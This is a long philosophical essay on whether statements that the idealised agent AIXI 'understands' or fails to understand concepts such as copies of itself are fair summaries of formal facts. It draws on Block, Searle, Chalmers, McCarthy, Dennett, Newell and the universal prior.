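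Another view would exclude both devices. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that intelligence has to avert the exponential explosion of search. AIXItl would fail this condition because its computing time doubles with every extra bit of program length. Block considers the condition ad hoc and points out that anyone who adopts it has conceded that internal processing matters. Legg and Hutter see no reason to include efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

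*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the lookup machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. Legg and Hutter respond that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Their measure gives agents with the same policy the same score, so it could not distinguish the two. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whereas Block means having thought or reason. Block and Legg and Hutter could therefore both be right about the table, which would be as capable as AIXI but might understand nothing.

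### Programs, machines and cakes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, went further than Block and argued that no program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with several batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, going only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another a set of questions about it, and the symbols they get back the answers. These answers may be as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them.

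A common reply is that the person is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle responds that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The person would then contain the whole system but still not know that the story was about a hamburger.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he denies that running the right program is enough. The same program could run on water pipes, which he considers the wrong kind of stuff because only something with the causal powers of a brain can have thoughts about things. By this standard, AIXI's definition, its policy and every algorithm for it cannot understand a concept, since "programs are not machines". A machine that ran one of the algorithms might understand something, but not because it ran the algorithm.

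The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this reasoning in *Re: No more Chinese rooms, please?* (1990), a newsgroup post, by applying it to baking. In the parody, recipes consist only of symbols, cakes are crumbly, and symbols are not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can never be enough to produce a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe can produce something crumbly even though the recipe itself is not. Likewise, a program is a formal object, but an implemented program is a physical system with causes and effects inside it. Chalmers adds that the failure of the person in the room to understand Chinese is irrelevant, because the person only carries out the program and the question is whether the resulting system understands.

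This reply depends on what it takes to implement a program, which Chalmers (2012) set out to define in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. A simple automaton has a list of rules, each giving a new internal state and an output for a particular state and input. A physical system implements the automaton if one can match its physical states to the formal ones so that every rule, including those never used, holds as a reliable causal connection. Searle had suggested that a wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation. But if an automaton has 1,000 components with ten possible values each, a physical system must satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions to implement it, and there is no reason to think that a wall satisfies them.

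Chalmers then argues that most mental properties depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Flying does not depend only on this pattern, because an aeroplane can have the same internal pattern on the ground. For conscious experience, Chalmers imagines giving someone a silicon copy of one of their brain circuits and a switch between the two. If flipping the switch turned their experience of red into blue, they could not notice, because their thoughts and reactions would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience would not change. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) disagrees, arguing that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it.

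Hutter's equation for AIXI determines the best action without giving a procedure that always finds it, just as "the cake that the judges would like best" picks out a cake without explaining how to bake it. Chalmers's account of what it is to implement a computation therefore doesn't apply to AIXI in general, because AIXI is not a computation. It does apply to AIXI's computable relatives, and for them the choice of algorithm matters. A device that looks up its actions in a table and a program that weighs hypotheses could have the same policy but different patterns of cause and effect. Chalmers cites Block's lookup tables as a reason not to rest the case for machine minds on behaviour alone.

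Legg and Hutter reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that if understanding makes no difference to an agent's performance, it is of no practical concern to them, and they are not sure how one would define it. If it does make a difference, their measure of intelligence partly captures it, because the measure covers performance in all well-defined situations. The first point explains why Searle's question doesn't interest them, but it does not show that the room understands Chinese.

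The other step does not show that AIXI understands more than any other agent, even though AIXI has the highest score. The score is a weighted sum over environments, and an agent can maximise the sum without doing best in every environment. IBM's Deep Blue played excellent chess but could do nothing else, and by Legg and Hutter's reckoning its score is very low. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so one can infer almost nothing about an agent's performance there from its total score.

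### Is it a category mistake?

None of these accounts implies that the written definition understands anything. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called it a "category mistake" to treat something as if it belonged to a different kind of thing. In his example, a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges and libraries asks where the University is, as though it were one more building. Saying that an equation understands copies is a similar mistake, because equations do not take in information, act or change.

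The critic in the LessWrong thread was therefore right about the equation. But an equation understands neither apples nor copies of itself, and the claimant was trying to describe a particular limitation. A charitable reader would conclude that the claimant was talking about something other than the equation.

The policy is a less obvious case. Ryle thought that many mental words describe dispositions, and Block quotes his view that to have one is "not to be in a particular state or to undergo a particular change". Glass is brittle because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. A policy lists what an agent would do after every possible history, so it is a natural way to write down a disposition. But a list of ways to break the glass is not itself brittle. Likewise, a policy could understand nothing even if it describes the behaviour of something that understands.

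People ignore this distinction in ordinary speech without confusion. "The perfect chess strategy avoids this trap" means that anyone who followed the strategy would avoid the trap. "AIXI understands copies" could similarly be short for "anything that behaved as AIXI does would understand copies". The longer sentence makes no category mistake, but it could still be false. Whether such talk helps predict behaviour, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", is a separate question.

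One difficulty is that no physical machine can behave as AIXI does over an unlimited lifetime. According to the standard theories of conditionals, "if A were the case, B would be" is trivially true when A is impossible. If an AIXI machine were impossible in this sense, it would be true both that such a machine would understand copies and that it would not.

However, the machine is logically possible. Legg and Hutter point out that standard physics has no uncomputable laws, but they allow that the universe might turn out to be uncomputable, and this idea contains no contradiction. As with the lookup machine, logical possibility is enough to test a claim about a concept. The machine would be part of a world that no program could fully simulate, which complicates any claim about whether it understands itself.

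Short lifetimes cause a different problem. Suppose that AIXI has two possible actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of two cycles. Its table has one row for the first cycle and four for the second, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible tables. Anyone could build all 32 as simple gadgets, and one of them would behave exactly as AIXI does. Since a gadget with five rows does not understand copies, the conditional is false unless it is limited to long lifetimes.

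For long lifetimes, the answer depends on the account of understanding. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the conditional is true if the verifier approves of AIXI's outputs, because everything with the same policy produces the same outputs. If Block is right about processing, the conditional is false, because the table device behaves as AIXI does and understands nothing. Block extends his argument to unlimited lifetimes by imagining a lookup machine whose list keeps growing for ever. He argues that even the capacity to converse indefinitely would not be logically sufficient for intelligence. Searle would reject the conditional for any lifetime, since behaviour does not guarantee the right causal powers.

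Considering agents that behave almost as AIXI does may not avoid these problems, because such agents can still choose differently from AIXI. An ε-optimal policy must choose AIXI's action whenever that action is better than every alternative by more than ε, but it can differ where the margin is smaller. In Newcomb's problem with a copied AIXI, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000s - 1{,}000$ dollars more than taking both, where $s$ is the share of the weight on programs in which the contents match the choice. If $s$ is 0.11%, the difference is $100. An agent guaranteed only to come within $200 of the best result might take both boxes where AIXI takes one. MC-AIXI-CTW, with its much smaller hypothesis class, could differ from AIXI in many more cases.

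The conditional is more useful for claims about what AIXI cannot understand. If AIXI's policy gives wrong answers about copies, every system that follows it gives the same answers, whether it looks them up in a table or weighs every program. A wrong answer does not always show a lack of understanding. Block mentions intelligent beings who pretend to be stupid, and Thórisson and Kremelberg note that an agent can fail at a task for reasons unrelated to its understanding. But AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would not pretend if it expected the right answer to bring the most reward. Supporting the claim about copies would require finding histories in which AIXI gives the wrong answer even though the right one would bring it more reward.

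## When is "it understands" a fair summary of formal facts?

The claimant in the 2011 thread defended "AIXI cannot understand copies of itself" as a readable version of a more complex formal fact. People often shorten technical facts this way. When a technician says a printer "thinks it is out of paper", everyone takes this to mean that a sensor is in a certain state. Such a sentence misleads only if it implies more than the fact behind it. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways to check whether a sentence does this, mostly with machines much simpler than AIXI in mind.

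### What a thermostat believes

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued that it is legitimate to say a machine has beliefs or other mental qualities when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

His simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs and the goal that the room should be OK.

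| Temperature | Ascribed belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | The room is too cold | Turns the heat on |
| Within a degree of the setting | The room is OK | Leaves the heat as it is |
| A degree or more above the setting | The room is too hot | Turns the heat off |

The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, about whether the heat is on, or about its own beliefs.

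McCarthy doubts that a single rule can define belief for every machine. He instead lists criteria for judging the whole set of beliefs ascribed to a machine. The beliefs should be consistent, include their own obvious consequences, and change for good reasons, such as a new observation. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. A set with fewer beliefs is better if it explains the behaviour equally well, which is why McCarthy ascribes none to stones. The thermostat's three beliefs meet these criteria.

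For a single thermostat the benefit is modest, as McCarthy admits, but the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. They also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Each possibility pointed to a different part to check. (The fault turned out to be a stuck valve.)

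McCarthy says that a thermostat believes "the room is too cold", but he sees no need to add that it understands the concept of "too cold", because the internal structure of that sentence is part of our language and not of the thermostat. Someone who understands "too cold" can also apply it to soup or spring weather. The thermostat has one state for the whole sentence, and no part of that state corresponds to "cold". McCarthy calls understanding a difficult notion and suggests that it involves knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions.

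If we hear that a person does not understand copying, we expect them to answer many questions incorrectly, such as what a copy will do or whether it remembers its original's childhood. By McCarthy's standard, it is legitimate to say that AIXI does not understand copying only if AIXI would make errors on just as wide a range of questions. No program computes AIXI, but that does not establish that AIXI would make those errors.

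### Ascription as prediction

For Dennett, mental language is justified when it helps predict behaviour. You could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, which he calls the physical stance, or from what its program is designed to do, which he calls the design stance. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer knows the position and wants to win, and then looking for its best move. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) summarises the test as whether the intentional stance improves our predictions beyond what the physical stance provides.

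Correct predictions alone don't make "it understands" a fair summary. In a 1981 essay, *True Believers*, Dennett describes a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone could already predict that, so attributing beliefs to the lectern adds nothing.

AIXI seems a good candidate for the intentional stance because nobody can predict it by running it. McCarthy makes the related point that ascribing beliefs to ordinary programs can lead to general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would provide. For the two-environment agent in the counterfactual mugging, "It believes the coin landed tails and wants money, so it will refuse to pay" is a correct prediction because "believes" and "wants" stand in for the probabilities and rewards in the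 agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, "It does not understand copies, so it will take both boxes" has the same form, but nothing in AIXI's definition corresponds to "understands". AIXI's choice there depends on the weights of its programs.

Allen Newell thought that knowledge was more than a convenient way of talking. Engineers describe computers at several levels, including circuits, logic gates and programs that manipulate symbols. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposes another level above the symbols, where an agent has only goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. The law at this level is that if an agent knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this law yields its behaviour.

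How the agent stores its knowledge does not matter at this level. In Newell's example, a good chess player looking at a position might use the fact that the queen can take a pawn, or that it could if the bishop moved. A table of all such facts would be infinite, so a real player has to work them out as needed.

The knowledge level often fails to determine what an agent does. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess secretly signals to her lover which of two doors to open. One hides a tiger, and the other hides her rival, whom he would have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knew and wanted, we could not tell which door she chose. One could remove such gaps by giving the agent a complete set of preferences that dictates every choice. Newell objects that the agent's knowledge of its surroundings would then no longer explain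 its actions.

Newell and Dennett had the same kind of system in mind, but Dennett's stances depend on the observer, whereas Newell considered levels real because not every system has them. An arbitrary electronic circuit, for example, cannot be described in terms of logic gates, so if a circuit can be, that is a fact about the circuit. Newell acknowledged that his theory assumes knowledge is about something but does not explain how.

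Hutter's equation resembles what Newell called a knowledge-level description, since it derives actions from observations and a goal without giving a mechanism. Newell thought that a full account of an intelligent system also needs the symbol level below, where a program produces the behavior. AIXI in general has no such level because no program computes it. In Newell's terms, the equation specifies what a system with certain knowledge should do, and it can do so exactly even if no such system exists.

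### Knowledge as what a system can rule out

The logic of knowledge leaves less to the observer's judgement. In *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. For a machine, these are the situations in which its internal state would be the same.

Suppose there are only two situations, day and night, and a light sensor reads 1 by day and 0 by night. When it reads 1, the only situation that fits is day, so the sensor knows that it is day. Now suppose the sensor sticks at 0. Its reading then fits both situations, so at noon it does not know that it is day, and at midnight it does not know that it is night.

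This definition also settles McCarthy's case of a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. McCarthy wants to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so would help a repairer. Under this definition, it does still know, because its state still varies with the temperature.

The drawback is logical omniscience. A theorem of arithmetic is always true, so even the stuck sensor counts as knowing every theorem. Newell's theory has a similar consequence, since an agent that knows some axioms also knows everything that follows from them. He accepted this as an approximation that works when someone is finding their own bedroom but fails when a student is given new axioms, and he expected the symbol level to explain the failures. A designer who wants to know what information has reached a component can accept omniscience. But the stuck sensor does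 not understand arithmetic, so knowing in this sense is not enough for understanding.

The definition fits AIXI's way of learning quite well. In the earlier example with three programs, the agent goes left and receives 0, which leaves programs B and C. Both would have given a reward for going right, so the agent knows that going right would have been rewarded. It does not know which action will be rewarded next, because the answer differs between B and C. This treats the agent's hypotheses as the list of possible situations. If the true environment were missing from the list, the agent could "know" something false. The logic of knowledge rules this out by including the actual situation among the possibilities.

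### Programs named UNDERSTAND

A few years before McCarthy's article, McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) attacked his fellow computer scientists for using such words too freely. McDermott thought AI was then close to the border of crackpottery. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". He says the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

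*Truly Part of You*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, describes another practice that McDermott criticized. Some programs represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second node G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but makes it look far less impressive. Yudkowsky points out that the HAPPINESS node never contained anything except its name.

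The logic of knowledge passes McDermott's test. One can replace "knows" with "G0034s" throughout, and every theorem still follows, because the proofs use only the definition. Calling AIXI's mixture a "belief" passes for the same reason. The sentence about copies does much worse, because nobody would conclude from "AIXI does not G0034 copies of itself, because no program computes AIXI" that AIXI takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That expectation came from the English word that "G0034" replaces. A commenter in a 2014 discussion of AIXI went further and dropped the words "believes" and "thinks".

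Renaming has drawbacks too. A repairer who reads that a thermostat was in state G0034 at 30 degrees has to look up the state to see that anything is wrong, whereas "it believed the room was too cold" makes the fault obvious. The test also cannot show that a system lacks understanding, since labeling every part of a person's brain with a letter and a number would not change how much that person understands.

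### What to do with a suspect question

The critic's phrase "a wrong question" was familiar on LessWrong from posts Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. One sign of a wrong question, he says, is that you cannot imagine any concrete state of the world that would answer it. He recommends asking why it seems like a question at all. In his example, factory workers sort blue, egg-shaped "bleggs" from red, cube-shaped "rubes". Bleggs nearly always contain vanadium, and rubes nearly always contain palladium. A worker might find a purple egg that contains palladium, examine it completely, and still wonder whether it is really a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because the mind uses one category to link several features, so membership feels like a further fact.

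"Understands" links features in the same way. People who can predict what a copy will do can usually also explain copying and recognise a copy when they meet one, so one word covers all these abilities. AIXI might have some of them without the others. Someone who knew everything about AIXI's equation, and its action after every history, might still wonder whether it "really" understands copies. On Yudkowsky's view, they would have nothing left to find out. Searle would disagree because he thinks understanding depends on a physical system's causal powers, which can't be determined from the actions or the equation.

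The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred to replace a vague concept with an exact one, a method he called explication. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that supports more general laws. Carnap wanted the replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and, as far as the other three allow, simple. An explication can be better or worse for a purpose, but it is not true or false. The definition of knowledge in Fagin and colleagues is a good explication by this standard, although omniscience makes it less similar to the everyday concept. Anyone who wants to say that AIXI understands something could likewise choose an exact replacement for "understands" and state it, but nobody in the 2011 thread did.

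Carnap also held that many philosophical disputes are merely about words. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, thinks more of them are about substance than Carnap did, and his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes* proposes a way to tell which are which. The article starts from a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. Once people separate these two senses of "going round", they have nothing left to argue about.

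Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and looking for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, as part of the same dispute. People who disagree about whether someone is a murderer will probably still disagree about what that person did with a knife, so their dispute is not just about the word. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may struggle to find anything to disagree about if they can't say "planet". Chalmers also suggests replacing the word with numbered versions, one for each side's definition.

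In the LessWrong dispute, "understands₁" might mean "takes the action that brings the most reward when copies are involved", and "understands₂" might mean "forms a model of copies and uses it". The critic and the claimant could agree that a written definition does not understand₂ anything. Their dispute over understanding₁ was substantive because it depends on what AIXI does with the boxes, and the claimant conceded that point. With the word "understands" banned, they still disagree on whether a program that predicts every percept correctly can be wrong about the copy. "Wrong about" may need to be banned too, and Chalmers recommends repeating the test in such cases.

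The test can fail when a language has no other words for what is in dispute. If "good" were the only moral word, a ban on it would prevent people from expressing a real moral disagreement. Someone who shares Searle's view might say the same about "understands". Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare in English.

Cohnitz (2020) says that if a dispute turns out to be merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over, and that it can have revealed at most that the terms were unclear. Chalmers adds that a choice of word can still matter because of its associations, as with "torture" and "terrorism". Similarly, "AIXI cannot understand its own death" suggests that such an agent would be careless about dying, and a reader could come to believe that regardless of the formal fact.

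### Exact theories of ascription

McCarthy left his criteria vague on purpose. He did not expect two very different ascriptions to fit the same machine equally well, at least for machines of practical interest. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. Later researchers replaced his criteria with equations, which makes it possible to check his expectation.

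Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define a machine as a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An interpretation adds a model $\varphi(s \mid h)$, the probability of input $s$ if some hidden feature of the world has the value $h$, and a map $\psi$ that turns each state $y$ into a probability distribution over $h$. This distribution is the ascribed belief. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change by Bayes' rule. When the hidden feature does not change over time, this means that whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$,

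$$\psi(h \mid y') = \frac{\varphi(s \mid h)\,\psi(h \mid y)}{\sum_{h'} \varphi(s \mid h')\,\psi(h' \mid y)}.$$

One of their machines counts how often it has received each of two inputs, which we can call heads and tails. Suppose it has counted three heads and one tail. On one interpretation, it is estimating the bias of a coin and started out treating every bias as equally likely. The probability it gives to heads on the next toss is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. On another interpretation, it started out certain that the chance of heads was either 2/3 or 1/3, and treated the two as equally likely. Three heads and one tail make 2/3 four times as likely as 1/3, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/5.

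Both interpretations are consistent after every sequence of tosses, and both describe the same counter. Nothing in its workings determines whether it "believes" 2/3 or 3/5. Virgo and colleagues suggest that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, might determine which. The beliefs also need not match the world, since the definition does not mention the machine's actual surroundings.

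How a machine changes state still limits what we can ascribe to it. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, whose model contains nothing to learn. But a machine with finitely many states can have a nontrivial one only if some inputs rule out some changes of state. If every input could send the machine to any state, its states would not record anything.

The counter only observes, but *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* also covers systems that act. A system counts as a rational agent if its states can represent beliefs about a decision problem and its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) use only the system's behaviour rather than its internal states. They start with its policy and look for an imaginary environment in which that policy would be optimal. At each step, this environment returns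 an observation and a signal of success or no success. The agent sees the observation but not the signal. The policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The environment is then a permissible account of what the agent believes and wants.

Every system has at least one permissible account. If success never occurs whatever the agent does, for example, every policy is optimal. Requiring that a system's behaviour be the only optimal choice in some environment doesn't single out genuine agents either. McGregor and colleagues report a theorem that all deterministic policies, and no others, meet this requirement. The proof uses an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. Even a lectern meets the requirement, since standing still is the only optimal policy in an environment where any movement rules out success.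 Newell's objection to preferences that dictate every action applies here too, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an account would often explain anything. Their theory cannot yet rank one permissible account above another, so it lacks Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance be worth taking. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops the mathematics with coinduction, a technique for defining endless processes by what they do now and what they turn into next.

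Even sensible accounts of the same behaviour can conflict. In one example, an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding in its first step. If it succeeds, it enters place X, where only action A brings another success. If it fails, it enters place Y, where only action B brings success. The agent cannot tell X from Y. Since it needs only one success, it should choose B, which raises its overall chance of success from 90% to 100%.

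This agent's behaviour does not determine what it believes about where it is, because a different belief can always make up for a different goal. For example, two permissible accounts both lead to action B. On one, the agent is certain that it is in Y, because it updates as though it had not yet succeeded. On the other, it gives Y a probability of only 10%, but knows that a second success would not count.

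AIXI's policy has the same ambiguity. It is deterministic once we fix a rule for ties, so by the theorem it is uniquely optimal for some environment. A table device with the same policy would have the same permissible accounts. AIXI's equation contains a particular mixture, and if "belief" means the probabilities in that mixture, AIXI's beliefs are unique once someone has chosen the universal machine. But those beliefs are then part of how Hutter defined the policy, and people who saw only the actions could not recover them.

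McGregor and colleagues mention another limit that matters more for concepts. Someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Both beliefs describe the same jar, so a theory that represents beliefs as imaginary environments cannot distinguish them. It can show that an agent acts as if it had a copy, but not that the agent has the concept of a copy. McCarthy made the same distinction when he ascribed to the thermostat a belief about cold without the concept of "too cold".

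### When the word stands for a fact

"Understands" is fair shorthand if the speaker can state the fact without mental words and the conclusions a listener would naturally draw follow from that fact. It adds a claim beyond that fact when some of those conclusions depend on traits that usually occur together in people.

| Formal fact | Fair summary | Summary that adds a claim |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's remaining programs pay for going right | It knows that going right pays | It understands why going right pays |
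| AIXI's environments cannot respond to its policy | AIXI ignores rewards for what it would have done | AIXI does not understand Omega's offer |
| No program computes AIXI | None of AIXI's hypotheses is a program for AIXI's whole policy | AIXI cannot understand copies of itself |

Saying that AIXI does not understand Omega's offer correctly predicts that AIXI will refuse it. But it also implies that a better explanation might help, as it often does with people, and no explanation would make AIXI's environments respond to its policy. It further implies that refusing is a mistake, which causal decision theorists deny. Anyone who still wants to say it would have to defend a decision theory as well as a theorem.

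When a machine's beliefs can be interpreted in several ways, McCarthy counts it as believing something only if every reasonably good interpretation includes that belief. Judging only by the two interpretations above, the counter in the coin example therefore believes that heads is more likely than tails, but not that its probability is 2/3. "Cannot understand" needs even more support, because a single good interpretation on which the system does understand refutes it. The claimant in 2011 described one reading of AIXI's programs on which they leave out the copy, but needed to show that they leave it out on every reasonable reading.

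## Which formal facts could "AIXI understands this" report?

"Understands" can be fair shorthand for a formal fact, but the speaker has to choose which fact. For an agent that learns by weighing hypotheses, there are at least four reasonable candidates.

| Reading | What "AIXI understands this" would mean |
|---|---|
| Expression | At least one hypothesis in AIXI's class fits the concept |
| Learning | AIXI's weights come to favour such hypotheses when the evidence supports them |
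| Prediction | AIXI's forecasts become as good as those of someone who has the concept |
| Action | AIXI's choices become as good as those of someone who has the concept |

All four facts are usually true together in people, but some can be true of AIXI without the others. Anyone who thinks understanding also requires an internal model or the right physical causes could accept all four facts and still deny that AIXI understands anything.

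### Two orbs

Suppose two orbs each emit a 0 or a 1 every second, and an agent sees both. The agent gives a prior weight of 1/4 to the hypothesis that the second orb copies the first, and 3/4 to the hypothesis that the orbs behave like independent fair coins. Under both hypotheses, the first orb behaves like a fair coin.

If the second orb is copying, the two bits are certain to match. If the orbs are independent, they match half the time. Each match therefore doubles the odds in favour of copying, which start at 1 to 3 and stand at $2^n$ to 3 after $n$ matches. After ten matches they are 1,024 to 3, or about 341 to 1. The probability that the next two bits will match is then

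$$\frac{1024}{1027} \times 1 + \frac{3}{1027} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.9985.$$

From the start, the agent could express the idea of copying, but it took several matches to learn that the orbs were doing it. If copying had started with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent would have needed about a thousand matches just to reach even odds, and it would never have reached them if the orbs had gone dark after a hundred seconds.

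The agent can also predict well before it acts well. Suppose someone offers it a bet in which it wins $1 if the next two bits match and loses $1,000 if they differ. A person who knows that the second orb copies the first would accept. After ten matches, the agent puts the odds of another match at about 684 to 1, so it refuses, even though its forecast of 0.9985 is almost as good as the person's 1. One more match raises the odds to about 1,366 to 1, and the agent accepts.

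The agent has learned a relation between two streams of bits, but neither hypothesis describes what the bits mean. The first orb's bits might be coin tosses or the digits of an uncomputable number. Both hypotheses give each of these bits a probability of one half, so those probabilities cancel out of the odds.

### The dominance bound

AIXI's mixture comes with a general guarantee about prediction, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls dominance. The mixture $\xi$ adds up one term for each hypothesis $\nu$, so the probability it gives to some data $x$ is at least as large as any single term:

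$$\xi(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

To turn this into a statement about forecasts, we can score each predictor by its log loss, the $\log_2(1/p)$ bits that an ideal code needs for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability $p$. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of the predictor $\nu$. Under the universal prior, the last term is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$. The mixture's total loss therefore never exceeds that of $\nu$ by more than about that many bits, however long the data continue. With the orbs, the copying hypothesis has a weight of 1/4, so the limit is 2 bits. After ten matches, the agent has lost 1.996 bits more than someone who knew about the copying from the start.

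The bound holds for every sequence of data, including those no program could produce. Only the rival predictor has to be computable. Hutter gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is an uncomputable number. No hypothesis in the class describes this coin exactly, but a short program can estimate the chance from the tosses so far. Over a million tosses, that program loses only about ten bits more than someone who knows the exact chance, plus a small constant. The mixture loses at most the program's length in bits on top of that, so its predictions become as good as those of someone who knows the exact chance.

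The guarantee limits total error, so individual forecasts can still be odd. After an unbroken run of sunrises, the mixture gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day $2^{20}$ than on most days with similarly large numbers, because $2^{20}$ has a short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that some events do happen on "magic" dates, and that the limit on total error rules out many large errors of this kind.

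It can also be weak when the rival is complicated. If the shortest program that predicts as a certain mathematician does were $10^{14}$ bits long, the bound would allow the mixture to lose $10^{14}$ bits more than the mathematician. Hutter answers that experience reduces the remaining loss. Suppose an agent repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows about a million bits of loss. But once the agent has seen the picture, "the same again" is a very short description of what comes next, and a stronger theorem limits the future loss to little more than the length of that description. An agent that had read the mathematician's library would likewise have much less left to learn.

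### Would AIXI recognise a halting oracle?

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that solves the problem for every program.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, imagined a light in the sky that flashes on and off to give correct answers to halting questions. He argued that you could not tell just from watching the light that its answers were true, unless you could already solve such problems yourself. To benefit from the light, you would have to have been built to trust it.

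*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai, 2010) used the universal prior to argue that a mind can be highly intelligent yet incapable of philosophy. A Bayesian agent with this prior "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong". In the discussion that followed, a halting oracle became the standard example. A person who found a black box that solved one hard halting problem after another would soon suspect that it was an oracle, but the agent would never believe it. One critic asked what it could even mean for such an agent to realise that its prior is wrong, since the prior already determines how it responds to all evidence.

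On the expression reading, the claim about the box is right. A hypothesis that correctly answered every halting question would be a program that solves the halting problem, and no such program exists. AIXI therefore gives this hypothesis no weight, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero.

The agent sees only finitely many of the box's answers, and for any finite list of halting questions, some program prints all the right answers. No record of the box's answers therefore has a probability of zero, so the conclusion some people in the discussion drew, that the box would leave the agent helpless, does not follow. The person who had put the case for the box most strongly later withdrew the argument after realising that the prior covers programs that generate observations, not programs that define universes.

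AIXI could also learn to rely on the box. Suppose it asks about a program, gets the answer "halts", and later sees the program stop. As with the orbs, two streams of data match. Some of AIXI's hypotheses use the box's answers to predict how later runs turn out, and each confirmed answer shifts weight towards them. AIXI could come to trust Yudkowsky's light in the same way, without being built to trust it. Answers of "never halts" are harder to check because a program that is still running may stop later, though a mathematical proof can sometimes show whether it will.

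A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* objected that nobody could distinguish some computable impostors from an oracle. One such impostor answers "halts" whenever a proof shorter than some enormous length $N$, in a fixed system of axioms, shows that the program halts. Dai replied with a test, which is to ask the impostor about a program P that searches all those proofs for one showing that P itself halts. If P finds one, it runs forever; otherwise, it halts. If the axioms prove only true statements, there is no such proof, so P halts, but the impostor answers that it doesn't.

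This test only works if one can guess the impostor's axioms and $N$, so there are always more powerful impostors it can't rule out. A person may still conclude that the box is a true oracle, which AIXI cannot do. But a program could carry out Dai's reasoning about P, so AIXI's mixture includes predictors that forecast the answer "halts", and the person's extra belief doesn't change the forecast.

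### An orb that emits Chaitin's constant

A dialogue later posted on LessWrong makes the same point with Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine halts when fair coin flips supply its program. No program can compute all its digits, and they pass every computable test of randomness. They also encode the answers to questions about whether programs halt.

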